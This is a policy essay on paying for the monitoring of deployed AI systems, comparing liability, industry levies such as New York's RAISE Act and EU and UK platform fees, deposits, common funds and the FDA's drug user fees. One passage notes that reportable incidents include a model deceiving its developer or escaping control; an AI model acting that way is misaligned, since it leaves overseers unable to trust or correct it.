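The main cost to the firm comes from finding a fault, because it then faces an investigation and claims, including some from people who would otherwise never have connected their illness to the app. If those claims come to $500,000 and the investigation to $12,000, the larger sample raises the firm's expected costs by about $435,000. Finding the fault early prevents later harm and claims, and many companies would want to know for their customers' sake. But a firm that thinks only about money may prefer the small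 sample, particularly if victims rarely work out what happened.

Article 73's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it, so a firm that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report. A regulator can fine a company for having no monitoring plan, but it will struggle to prove that a better plan would have found more incidents.

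Developers can monitor their systems poorly without meaning to. In October 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in the system that a leading developer used to monitor its own AI agents.

Regulators often rely on what companies tell them. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They urged the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

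Developers required to monitor their own systems pay for that monitoring, but checking it costs public money. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the AI Office recover all its supervision and enforcement costs in cases of non-compliance with the rules for the AI systems it supervises. This doesn't fund checks that find no violation, and fines go into the EU's general budget.

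### The case for relying on liability

Some economists would question whether the law should prescribe monitoring at all. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it already has a reason to find faults early. It knows its own system better than any regulator does and can choose the cheapest way to monitor it. It would also have no reason to produce documents that serve no purpose.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a version of this argument with one developer, many identical households and two periods. Each household decides whether to buy the AI product. The product may harm its users, who will pay less for it if they understand the risk. It may also harm everyone else, for example by spreading false information, but the developer counts only its own share of that wider harm.

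Suppose there are 1,000 households, a licence is worth $5 to its buyer, and each licence sold does one cent of damage to every household. Each sale then does $10 of damage in total, twice what the licence is worth. The developer still sells, because it can charge $5 and bears only one cent of the damage itself. It would not sell if it had to pay the full $10.

The developer can also release the product to a small group in the first period to learn about it, then decide in the second whether to expand or withdraw it. A revised *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the same economists, makes the chance of learning something depend on the size of the group. With *μ* users, the chance is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain to learn something and *α* determines how quickly the chance rises. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 0.5, a developer that runs a trial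 with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of learning something. This trial is the closest the model comes to post-deployment monitoring, although real monitoring continues for as long as people use the product.

According to the 2023 paper, charging the developer for actual damage works if everyone agrees about the risks and the developer can pay. It fails if the law or the developer's assets limit how much the developer can lose, because the developer then ignores any damage above that limit. It also falls short if the developer is more optimistic about the risks than society is. A charge set in advance would avoid the problem of limited losses, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really expects, and the developer has a reason to misrepresent this.

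Difficulty proving what caused the harm has a similar effect, though the model leaves it out. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and monitoring that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. The monitoring is worth $5 million a year to society. The table shows what it is worth to the company.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected saving for the company |
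|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm and judges the risk correctly | 0.5% × $1 billion | $5 million |
| Company has only $50 million to lose | 0.5% × $50 million | $250,000 |
| Company thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is | 0.05% × $1 billion | $500,000 |
| Victims can prove the cause of a tenth of the harm | 0.5% × $100 million | $500,000 |

The company would buy the monitoring only in the first situation. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount the company has to lose, though an insurer may refuse to cover a billion-dollar loss that nobody knows how to price. A developer that has already failed has no money to pay.

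Instead of relying on liability, Guerreiro and his co-authors propose in the 2025 version that a regulator either approve a product or require a trial of a set size, then use the results to decide whether the product can stay on the market. This gives the best possible outcome in their model, but the model assumes that whatever a trial reveals becomes public. A real developer may see the results first, and may choose a trial that is unlikely to reveal much.

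Liability works best for harms that are quick, easy to trace and small compared with the company's assets, such as a leak of a business customer's data. The stroke is a harder case because its cause is uncertain and the companies his family would sue hold most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly addresses this. It covers software and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

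But a company can't disclose records it has already deleted. Liability alone may even encourage a company to keep fewer records, so it works better alongside a duty to keep them. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 19 of the AI Act will require providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The medicine app's firm deletes its logs after thirty days. If the app falls outside those rules, the family's case could depend on the conversation the daughter found on her father's phone.

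## Levies on developers that fund a public supervisor

Requiring developers to monitor their systems doesn't pay for a public supervisor to collect, compare and check their reports. A levy charges the industry for this work, and because it is compulsory, no developer can leave its rivals to pay. The hard parts are choosing a formula for the levy and keeping the supervisor funded when a company makes a loss, leaves the market or fails.

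### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to pay for the office that supervises them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the changes replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's AI safety law. The changes also added the charge on developers, which appeared in neither the California law nor earlier versions of the bill.

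The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, as amended, divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only large frontier developers pay the levy, so they will also cover the cost of reading smaller developers' reports.

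The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A large developer must give it a disclosure statement naming the developer's main owners and contacts, and renew the statement every two years. The office sets up a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents. It must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Large developers also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The office can pass reports to other agencies, and from January 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so outsiders may learn little before the first annual report.

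The retired man's stroke would not count as a critical safety incident. That term covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. It also covers certain disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The office can ask for more information by regulation. Unless it uses that power broadly, the levy will pay for supervision of rare disasters, and monitoring of everyday harm will need other funding.

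Large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs. The Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the department could base them on revenue, computing power or number of users, or make them equal. When the office opened registration on 10 November 2026, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers would have to pay assessments but gave no formula or amount.

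The department's other levies suggest how it might divide the cost among developers. Under New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect on New York business, while banks and cryptocurrency companies pay in whatever proportions the head of the department considers "just and reasonable". Another state law, also published by the New York State Senate, divides a cost among life insurers according to their investments in securities. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* describes the department's two-part formula for cryptocurrency companies. One part rises with the value of what a company trades and holds for customers, and the other divides the remaining cost equally among all licensees.

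Collection is stricter for those industries than for AI. Banks and insurers pay in quarterly instalments based on estimated costs, and the department settles the difference once it knows the actual costs. It can suspend the licence of a company that is more than 30 days late, but AI developers have no licence to suspend. The RAISE Act's penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosure statements. The penalty for an unpaid levy is "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean paying twice or only paying the original bill late. The Act also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without paying, which may worry a big company more than either penalty.

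The office's budget is also unclear. Asrow (2026) testified in February, in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, that it would be a stand-alone office, supported by the department, and a central authority on digital safety. That role extends beyond the RAISE Act, so someone will have to separate the costs that AI developers should cover from the rest. The office made its first full-time hire, a deputy director, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state attorney general is building a separate enforcement unit, and the Act does not make clear whether the levy also covers it.

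The main legal threat is federal. Spangler notes that a presidential order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Neither Spangler nor EconoTimes mentions a lawsuit against the Act.

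If a developer sues, it may rely on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that stops US states from unduly burdening interstate trade. MultiState thinks the Act's limited scope could help it survive such a challenge, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The levy's formula could also matter, because US courts expect a state tax on interstate business to be fairly apportioned and might apply a similar test to a levy on worldwide revenue. The formula for insurers avoids this problem by counting only New York premiums.

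### Dividing a $60 million budget

Suppose the office costs $60 million a year and three developers have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. The office would be large by American standards. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2026.

If *B* is the budget and *R*ᵢ is the revenue of developer *i*, its share under a revenue-based levy is

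*B* × *R*ᵢ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃).

The table compares this with some alternatives. The row for computing power assumes that the smallest company trains the biggest models and uses 40% of the three developers' training computation, while the other two use 30% each.

| Formula | Largest developer ($ million) | Middle developer ($ million) | Smallest developer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 36 | 18 | 6 |
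| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half by revenue, half equally | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Computing power | 18 | 18 | 24 |

A revenue-based levy costs every developer 0.06% of its revenue. Equal shares cost the largest developer 0.03% of its revenue and the smallest 0.2%. The mixed formula resembles the one for cryptocurrency companies. It makes some sense because certain costs, such as running the reporting channel, hardly depend on a developer's size.

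Companies may recover some share of a levy, called the pass-through, by raising their prices. With full pass-through of the revenue-based levy, a $20 subscription would go up by about 1.2 cents. If the levy were instead split equally among developers, the smallest would have to add 4 cents to recover its share and the largest only 0.7 cents, which would put the smallest at a slight disadvantage.

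Developers are most likely to pass on the full levy where competition has pushed prices down to costs, because none of them can absorb a new cost for long. A developer with market power would probably pass on less. Suppose it charges the most profitable price, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each subscription costs $10 to provide. A 0.06% levy on revenue would then affect its price as much as an extra 0.6 cents of cost per subscription, and it would pass on half of that, or 0.3 cents. An equal share doesn't rise with a company's sales, so in the short run it gives the company no reason to change its price.

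In any of these cases, customers would hardly notice. The formula matters much more to the companies.

### Levies on online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them. The EU calls this a supervisory fee, but it works as a levy because the Commission estimates its total costs and divides them among the services based on their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The Commission charged about €45 million in 2023 and about €58 million in 2024.

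The cap protects companies that are losing money, but it would work poorly for AI. If it applied to the three developers above and only one made a profit, of $10 billion, the levy would raise $5 million, a twelfth of the budget. AI developers can grow very large before they make a profit, so a supervisor that relied on such a levy could run short of money just as its work was increasing.

In the EU, profitable companies cover what other companies don't pay, up to their own caps. Meta objected that some companies with many users paid nothing because they had made a loss, which left others to pay too much. TikTok also challenged its fee, complaining that the Commission's method could count someone twice if they used both a phone and a laptop.

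Both companies won on procedural grounds in the EU's General Court in September 2025. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, rather than in the individual decisions setting each company's fee. It annulled those decisions but kept their effects in place for up to twelve months after the judgments became final, so the Commission could correct the mistake without first refunding the money. New York could face a similar argument if it sends out bills before adopting a formula by regulation.

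Britain bases its online safety fees on revenue, so a company can owe them even when it makes a loss. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom recovers its online safety costs from companies whose worldwide revenue from regulated services is at least £250 million, but exempts those that earn less than £10 million from these services in the UK. The first charging year is 2026–27. Ofcom expected to charge roughly 0.02% to 0.03% of a company's worldwide revenue from regulated services, so a company with £10 billion in such revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million.

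Ofcom had to do several years of work before it collected any fees from online companies. It paid for this work with licence income from users of the radio spectrum, which it would normally have handed to the Treasury, and the law lets it recover the money from online companies later. A new AI office would need a similar advance, because it would have to hire people before it could identify the companies to charge.

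### Charging by computing power, usage or risk

A levy can be based on revenue, which accountants already check. But many AI developers belong to companies that also sell advertising, cloud storage or groceries. The RAISE Act counts the revenue of all affiliates when deciding which developers are large. If the department used the same measure to divide the levy, a company with a big retail business would pay mostly on sales unrelated to AI. Ofcom counts only revenue from regulated services, which is fairer but invites disputes about how much of a bundle's price belongs to each product.

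Computing power may be a better guide to how much supervision a developer needs. Faivre and Cen suggest that a charge to fund oversight could be based on the computation used to train the most advanced models. Deciding which developers the law covers already requires an estimate of this computation. But a developer whose model nobody uses would pay as much as one whose equally large model has a billion users. Developers could also move training abroad, or reduce their bills through more efficient methods that don't improve safety. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every form of training might discourage companies from adapting a model to their own needs. The medicine-app firm, for instance, might skip the extra training that would make its assistant careful about blood thinners.

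A charge on usage would follow the number of people exposed to a system. The usual measure is tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. But a charge on tokens sold to customers would miss training and anything a developer does with its models internally, which is one of the risks the New York office must watch. TikTok's complaint also shows that even counting users can cause a dispute. (A tax on AI output that customers pay directly has problems of its own, which belong with customer charges.)

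In principle, the fairest levy would charge the riskiest developers most, much as US deposit insurance charges riskier banks more. AI supervisors don't yet have the loss records that make this possible in banking. They might use incident reports instead, but this could discourage developers from looking for problems. If every report shifted another $200,000 of the bill to the company that sent it, a developer that looked hard for problems would pay more than one that ignored them. A safer rule would charge more for things a company can't hide by failing to look, such as selling a model for medical use.

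For a new office, revenue from AI services is probably the best starting basis for the levy, perhaps with a small equal charge on each developer for fixed costs. Revenue is a crude measure of risk, but it is good enough for a levy that only has to pay for supervision. Faivre and Cen make a similar point about rates. A tax meant to discourage harm should roughly match the damage done by each extra unit of activity, which is very hard to estimate for AI, while one meant to fund oversight only needs to raise enough money without distorting the market more than necessary.

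### Keeping the money for monitoring

A government can collect money from AI companies and spend it on something other than supervising them. Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue doesn't automatically go to the people who were harmed or to preventing further harm. A legislature that wants the revenue spent that way should earmark it (reserve it by law for a stated purpose), but then the government can't move the money if needs change.

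Earmarking doesn't guarantee the right amount, either. Suppose a law sets a permanent tax of 0.06% on AI revenue and reserves the proceeds for the office. If the three developers' total revenue doubled to $200 billion, the office would receive $120 million whether or not it had useful work for the extra money. If their revenue halved, it would receive $30 million, perhaps in the middle of a major investigation. A levy that recovers costs, as in New York and the EU, would still raise $60 million in both cases, because the rate would fall to 0.03% or rise to 0.12%.

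US fuel taxes, which Faivre and Cen cite as an example of money raised for a particular service, show how a fixed rate can fall short. The taxes are the main source of federal highway funding, but Congress last raised the federal petrol tax in 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly had to top up the highway fund from general taxation.

Cost recovery also has a weakness, because an office that can bill someone else has little reason to economise. Asrow told legislators that the department's team supervising cryptocurrency companies, which those companies pay for, had tripled in size under her leadership. This may well have been necessary, since the industry was growing and the team had been small. Still, a legislature would be wise to approve the total each year and require the office to publish what it spends on reviewing reports, investigating and issuing warnings.

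Congress would also have to pass a federal levy. Faivre and Cen see an advantage for taxes here, since the Senate can pass major tax and spending bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress could probably pass the tax this way, but a duty to report incidents might still need 60 votes because reconciliation restricts provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

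### When there is no developer to charge

Some AI models have no developer that a supervisor can bill. The developer may have released the weights for anyone to download and run, or it may have gone out of business while people were still using the model.

A levy can still reach some developers that release their models openly. A large company that publishes weights still has revenue, and the RAISE Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But the developer may be a small laboratory below the revenue threshold, or a foreign company with no office or assets in New York. MultiState notes that the final version of the Act also leaves out "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, although an earlier version covered them.

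Faivre and Cen mention that a tax aimed at harm from the pursuit of profit might exempt open-weight models. There is a reasonable case for this, because the developer gives away something useful and may earn little from it. But an exemption doesn't reduce the cost of monitoring. Open models may even cost more to monitor, since the developer has no logs and an investigator has to approach each host or user separately. If the developer doesn't pay, then other developers, the companies that host or use the model, or taxpayers have to. Charging hosts is practical when a model runs on rented servers, because they already know and bill their customers. No one can charge for a copy on a private computer, so general taxation has to cover whatever monitoring of those copies is possible.

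A levy that recovers costs adjusts automatically if a developer fails. If the smallest company in the example closes, the other two pay $40 million and $20 million, and the office keeps its full budget. But the failed company also stored logs, answered complaints and repaired its models, and the office has never paid for that work. Hospitals that depend on one of those models may need months to replace it, and investigators may still want the logs years later.

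The supervisor could require a deposit before a developer releases a model widely, and return it when the model is no longer in use. If keeping logs, running a complaints channel and warning customers would cost $2 million a year for five years, the deposit would be $10 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up might not have the cash and could instead buy a guarantee from a bank or insurer. At a fee of 2% a year, a $10 million guarantee would cost $200,000 a year, though a guarantor might charge much more to a company that looked likely to fail.

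The deposit has to be more than a developer's own promise to pay, as coal mining shows. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land after mining, but some states let financially strong companies rely on their own promise to pay. Several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding. A supervisor that accepted a developer's balance sheet as security would repeat this mistake, because the security would disappear when the supervisor needed it.

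The other solution is a common fund. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the companies responsible for a hazardous waste site pay for the clean-up if the government can find them and they have the money. For abandoned sites, Congress created a trust fund. It filled the fund largely through taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals, and later added a small tax on corporate income, so an oil company could end up paying for a site it had never used.

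The US Superfund taxes, which funded the cleanup of hazardous waste, expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not renew them for more than 25 years. The waste remained dangerous, but the fund ran down, and general taxpayers took over most of the cost. A tax on chemicals returned in 2022 and one on oil in 2023. Abandoned AI models could pose the same problem, since copies may circulate for many years. A fund for them should either have no expiry date or build up a reserve while the industry is doing well.

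A common fund burdens start-ups less than deposits do, but it makes careful companies pay for careless ones. A modest deposit could cover the first year or two after a failure, with a fund covering anything beyond that. Nobody can recall every copy of a published model the way a contractor can remove polluted soil from a waste site, so the fund would pay mainly for tracking problems and warning people.

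### Few payers, relocation and new companies

With only three payers, the largest supplies 60% of the office's money. If it left New York, the other two would have to pay $45 million and $15 million, and their rate would rise from 0.06% to 0.15% of revenue. They would probably object, and the state might soften its supervision to keep the largest company from leaving. A reserve worth six months of costs would give the office time to adjust and help if a payer went to court, as Meta and TikTok did. The reserve would not stop the largest company from using its importance to pressure politicians. But under a levy, unlike voluntary funding, the company can't reduce its payment simply because it dislikes an investigation.

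Developers may have little reason to leave New York to avoid the levy. The RAISE Act applies to models developed or operating in the state, so a developer that moved its laboratory to New Jersey would still have to pay unless it also gave up its New York customers. If those customers provided 3% of each developer's revenue, the levy would equal 2% of what each developer earned in the state. That is a real cost, but few companies would give up a market that size to avoid it.

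The objection is stronger if many states copy New York. Twenty offices with the same budget would cost the three developers $1.2 billion a year, or 1.2% of their revenue, and would duplicate much of each other's work. This is a good argument for a federal office or one shared by states, but a weaker argument for blocking New York's levy while no federal equivalent exists.

A levy could also protect established developers from competition by new companies. The $500 million threshold prevents most of this, but companies may try to stay just below it. This is a common effect of tax thresholds, and Faivre and Cen also warn about it. The strength of the incentive depends on the formula. Suppose a fourth developer's revenue rises to $501 million. Under a revenue-based levy it would owe about $300,000. Under equal shares it would owe $15 million, or 3% of its revenue, and could save money by turning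 customers away. New York could remove the jump by charging only for revenue above $500 million, and the fourth developer would then owe about $600.

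## Regulatory fees: the record of US drug regulation

A regulatory fee is easier to collect than a levy, because the company that pays it needs something from the regulator. The best-studied example is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug makers pay for most of the FDA's work on new medicines. A typical decision had been taking more than two years, and companies agreed to pay if the FDA accepted deadlines. For the first ten years, the fees paid for almost no monitoring of drugs already on sale.

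### How the fees work

A drug maker pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to review a new drug, and an annual "program fee" for each approved product. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the rates below. The US fiscal year starts in October, so the 2027 rates already apply.

| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
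| Application that doesn't | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

A product is one strength of a medicine in one form, such as a 10 mg tablet. A company pays for at most five products under one approval. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small company can ask the FDA to waive it on its first application.

The FDA works out the total first and then divides it. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) starts from a base of $1,434.4 million and adds $72.2 million for inflation, $4 million for hiring and keeping staff, $4.9 million for new posts and $40.6 million for the direct costs of new projects. That makes $1,556 million. By law, 20% comes from application fees and 80% from program fees. If *T* is the total, *A* the expected number of full-fee applications and *P* the number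 of products that pay, then

application fee = 0.2*T* / *A* and program fee = 0.8*T* / *P*.

For 2026, *A* was 66.469, the average for the previous ten years, counting each application without clinical data as half. The program fee implies that *P* was about 2,815.

The formula largely removes the FDA's incentive to approve more drugs for the sake of program fees, because another approval adds to *P* and lowers everyone's rate while the target stays the same. Relying mostly on program fees also keeps income steady. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, application fees for 2024 were 25% below forecast but program fees were 6% above, so the total was almost exactly on target. The FDA pools all the money and doesn't regard it as payment for a particular service. The program fee is therefore close to a levy, though drug makers accept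 it as part of a bargain.

In fiscal year 2025 the FDA collected $1.458 billion in fees and spent $1.360 billion in fees on the programme, covering 77% of its cost. Fees fund nearly as large a share of the FDA's drug work as a whole. They provide $1.813 billion of the $2.498 billion human drugs budget for 2026, or 73%, including fees on generic drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

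The law expires every five years. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and "performance goals". The FDA sets out the goals in a commitment letter, and Congress then has to pass a new law. The main goals are deadlines for decisions on drugs, which the FDA can meet by either approving or rejecting them. It aims to decide on most drugs within ten months (originally twelve) and on priority drugs within six.

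Companies have good reason to pay the application fee, because getting a drug approved even slightly sooner can cover it. A drug that sells $500 million a year brings in the $4.6 million fee in less than four days.

Congress also wanted to stop fees from replacing tax money, so the FDA can collect and spend them only if it meets three conditions each year:

- Congress must give the FDA as a whole at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, after inflation.
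- An appropriations act must specify the amount of fees.
- The FDA must spend at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, after inflation.

These minimums are now low. In 2025 the minimum appropriation was $1.594 billion and the actual appropriation was $3.522 billion, so Congress could have cut funding by more than half without triggering refunds to companies. The minimum for spending on drug review was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Both minimums rise with inflation, but not with the number of drugs on sale or the number of people who take them.

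The third condition is meant to protect public funding, but it can also reduce the money available for monitoring if monitoring doesn't count as review. Suppose an agency's appropriation stays at $100 million a year for ten years, and it must spend at least $40 million of that on review, a minimum that rises by 3% a year with inflation. After ten years, the minimum reaches about $54 million, and the money left for everything else, including monitoring, falls from $60 million to about $46 million.

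### Vioxx and the 2007 law

The table shows how the permitted safety work grew. The figures for fees collected come from the FDA's financial report, while the safety sums are what the government planned when Congress passed each law.

| Fiscal years | Fees collected | Monitoring after approval that fees could fund | Planned for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | $329 million | Almost none | None |
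| 1998–2002 | $680 million | Almost none | None |
| 2003–2007 | $1,436 million | Newly approved drugs, for up to three years | About $70 million |
| 2008–2012 | $2,849 million | Drugs of any age | About $370 million |

The limits applied to Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but the FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. By then, the 2002 law allowed some fee-funded monitoring, but only of drugs approved from October 2002 onwards, so the FDA could not use the annual fees Merck paid on Vioxx to monitor it.

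More money might not have been enough. The FDA already knew about the 2000 trial, and its main difficulty was that it could not order Merck to change the label.

But the agency's priorities followed its funding. A committee of the National Academies reported in 2006 that fees made up 42.5% of the FDA drug centre's $518 million budget. The centre had used its added staff largely to shorten reviews and do related work, such as meeting with companies, and the committee warned that limited resources could delay the detection of risks.

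Congress responded in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which let the agency require post-approval studies and order label changes. The Act also removed the three-year limit on fee-funded monitoring. The FDA and the industry had agreed on about $29 million a year for safety work. Congress added $225 million over five years, rising from $25 million in 2008 to $65 million in 2012. So legislators reacting to a scandal secured more of the new safety money than the negotiation did.

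Fees can now pay for collecting and reviewing reports of harm, building better data systems and analytical tools, and enforcing required studies. They can't pay for checking most advertisements once a drug is on sale. In 2025, $10 million, or 0.7% of the fees spent that year, went to Sentinel, the FDA's system for active surveillance of health records. The total spent on monitoring is harder to establish because the FDA's financial report divides spending by office and type of expense, without separating work done before approval from work done after.

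The workload formula also favours reviewing. Each year the FDA forecasts its work to decide whether fees should rise. For its drug centre, it counts new applications (115 in 2024), meetings with companies (4,028) and several kinds of document, including those about required studies. It doesn't count reports of harm, so a surge in reports from patients would not directly raise fees, whereas more requests for meetings could.

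The current law expires on 30 September 2027. Negotiators finished their technical talks in May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, and the FDA published a draft commitment letter in August covering fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The FDA scheduled a public meeting for September and invited comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The industry group BIO, in *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), expects the draft to keep the existing review timelines and add outside assessments of what determines whether a drug succeeds at its first review.

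Patients have a smaller role than companies. According to FDA minutes, after the last negotiating session patient and consumer groups asked for short meetings to explain the technical material. They also asked whether the agency would publish its recommended changes to the law. The FDA agreed to consider both requests.

If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees. Its reserve at the end of 2025 was enough to last about eleven and a half weeks. The agency therefore has a strong reason to reach a deal that the industry will support.

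### Whether faster review made drugs less safe

In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

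The FDA found mistakes in the data. The corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true gap could be small. Four or five errors also matter a good deal when there are only about 24 cases.

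The comparison can't establish that deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on doubtful ones. Approvals of riskier drugs would then cluster just before the deadline even if nobody rushed.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question and found that decisions pile up before deadlines, and that drugs approved just before them had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. In their own data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's letter answering the 2008 paper, so they were defending their agency's record, but their point about confounding is fair. Their non-significant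 result doesn't rule out a real effect, particularly when serious problems are this rare.

The economist Mary Olson studied review speed using 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarizes her study and comes from AHRQ, the US agency that partly funded it. The average review took 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–1992 and under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. Olson counted the serious reactions reported to the FDA in each drug's first two years, and adjusted for how widely patients used the drug, how novel it was and other differences.

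A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths. The average drug in the study had about 312 reports of serious reactions, so 12% is roughly 37 more. The reports are passive, so their number depends on doctors' willingness to submit them as well as on the harm itself, and a report doesn't prove that the drug was to blame. The study also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug ten months sooner.

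Once Olson accounted for the speed of review, the fees themselves showed little association with reported harm. If fees affected safety, they probably did so by speeding up review, so fees that paid for something else, such as monitoring, need not have the same effect.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) gives the most favourable assessment. It uses drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate what earlier access was worth. Producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion, which the paper equates to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. Its "extreme upper bound" on years of life lost is about 56,000, which assumes that the fee law caused every safety withdrawal since it began and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

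The years saved are the total economic gain, including producers' gains, converted at $100,000 per year of life, not a count of patients who lived longer. We can infer this because $14 billion divided by 140,000 and $31 billion divided by 310,000 both equal $100,000.

The upper bound on the harm is also doubtful, because it relies on reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. Using those reports, Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of patients on Vioxx with those of patients on similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of the 88,000 cases were fatal and each death took 16 years of life, patients would have lost about 620,000 years of life to Vioxx alone. That is eleven times the supposed maximum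 for all withdrawn drugs and twice the highest estimate of the gain.

One widely used drug can therefore decide the result of a cost-benefit study of the fee law, and such a study needs better data on harm than passive reports provide. The Vioxx case doesn't prove that the law did more harm than good. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even on a slower timetable.

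The Vioxx case also suggests how much harm good monitoring can prevent. The drug was on sale for a little over five years. If the harm was spread evenly over that time, Graham's lower estimate comes to more than 16,000 cases a year. Withdrawing the drug a year earlier would have prevented about that many, without slowing approval.

### The EU's fees for monitoring

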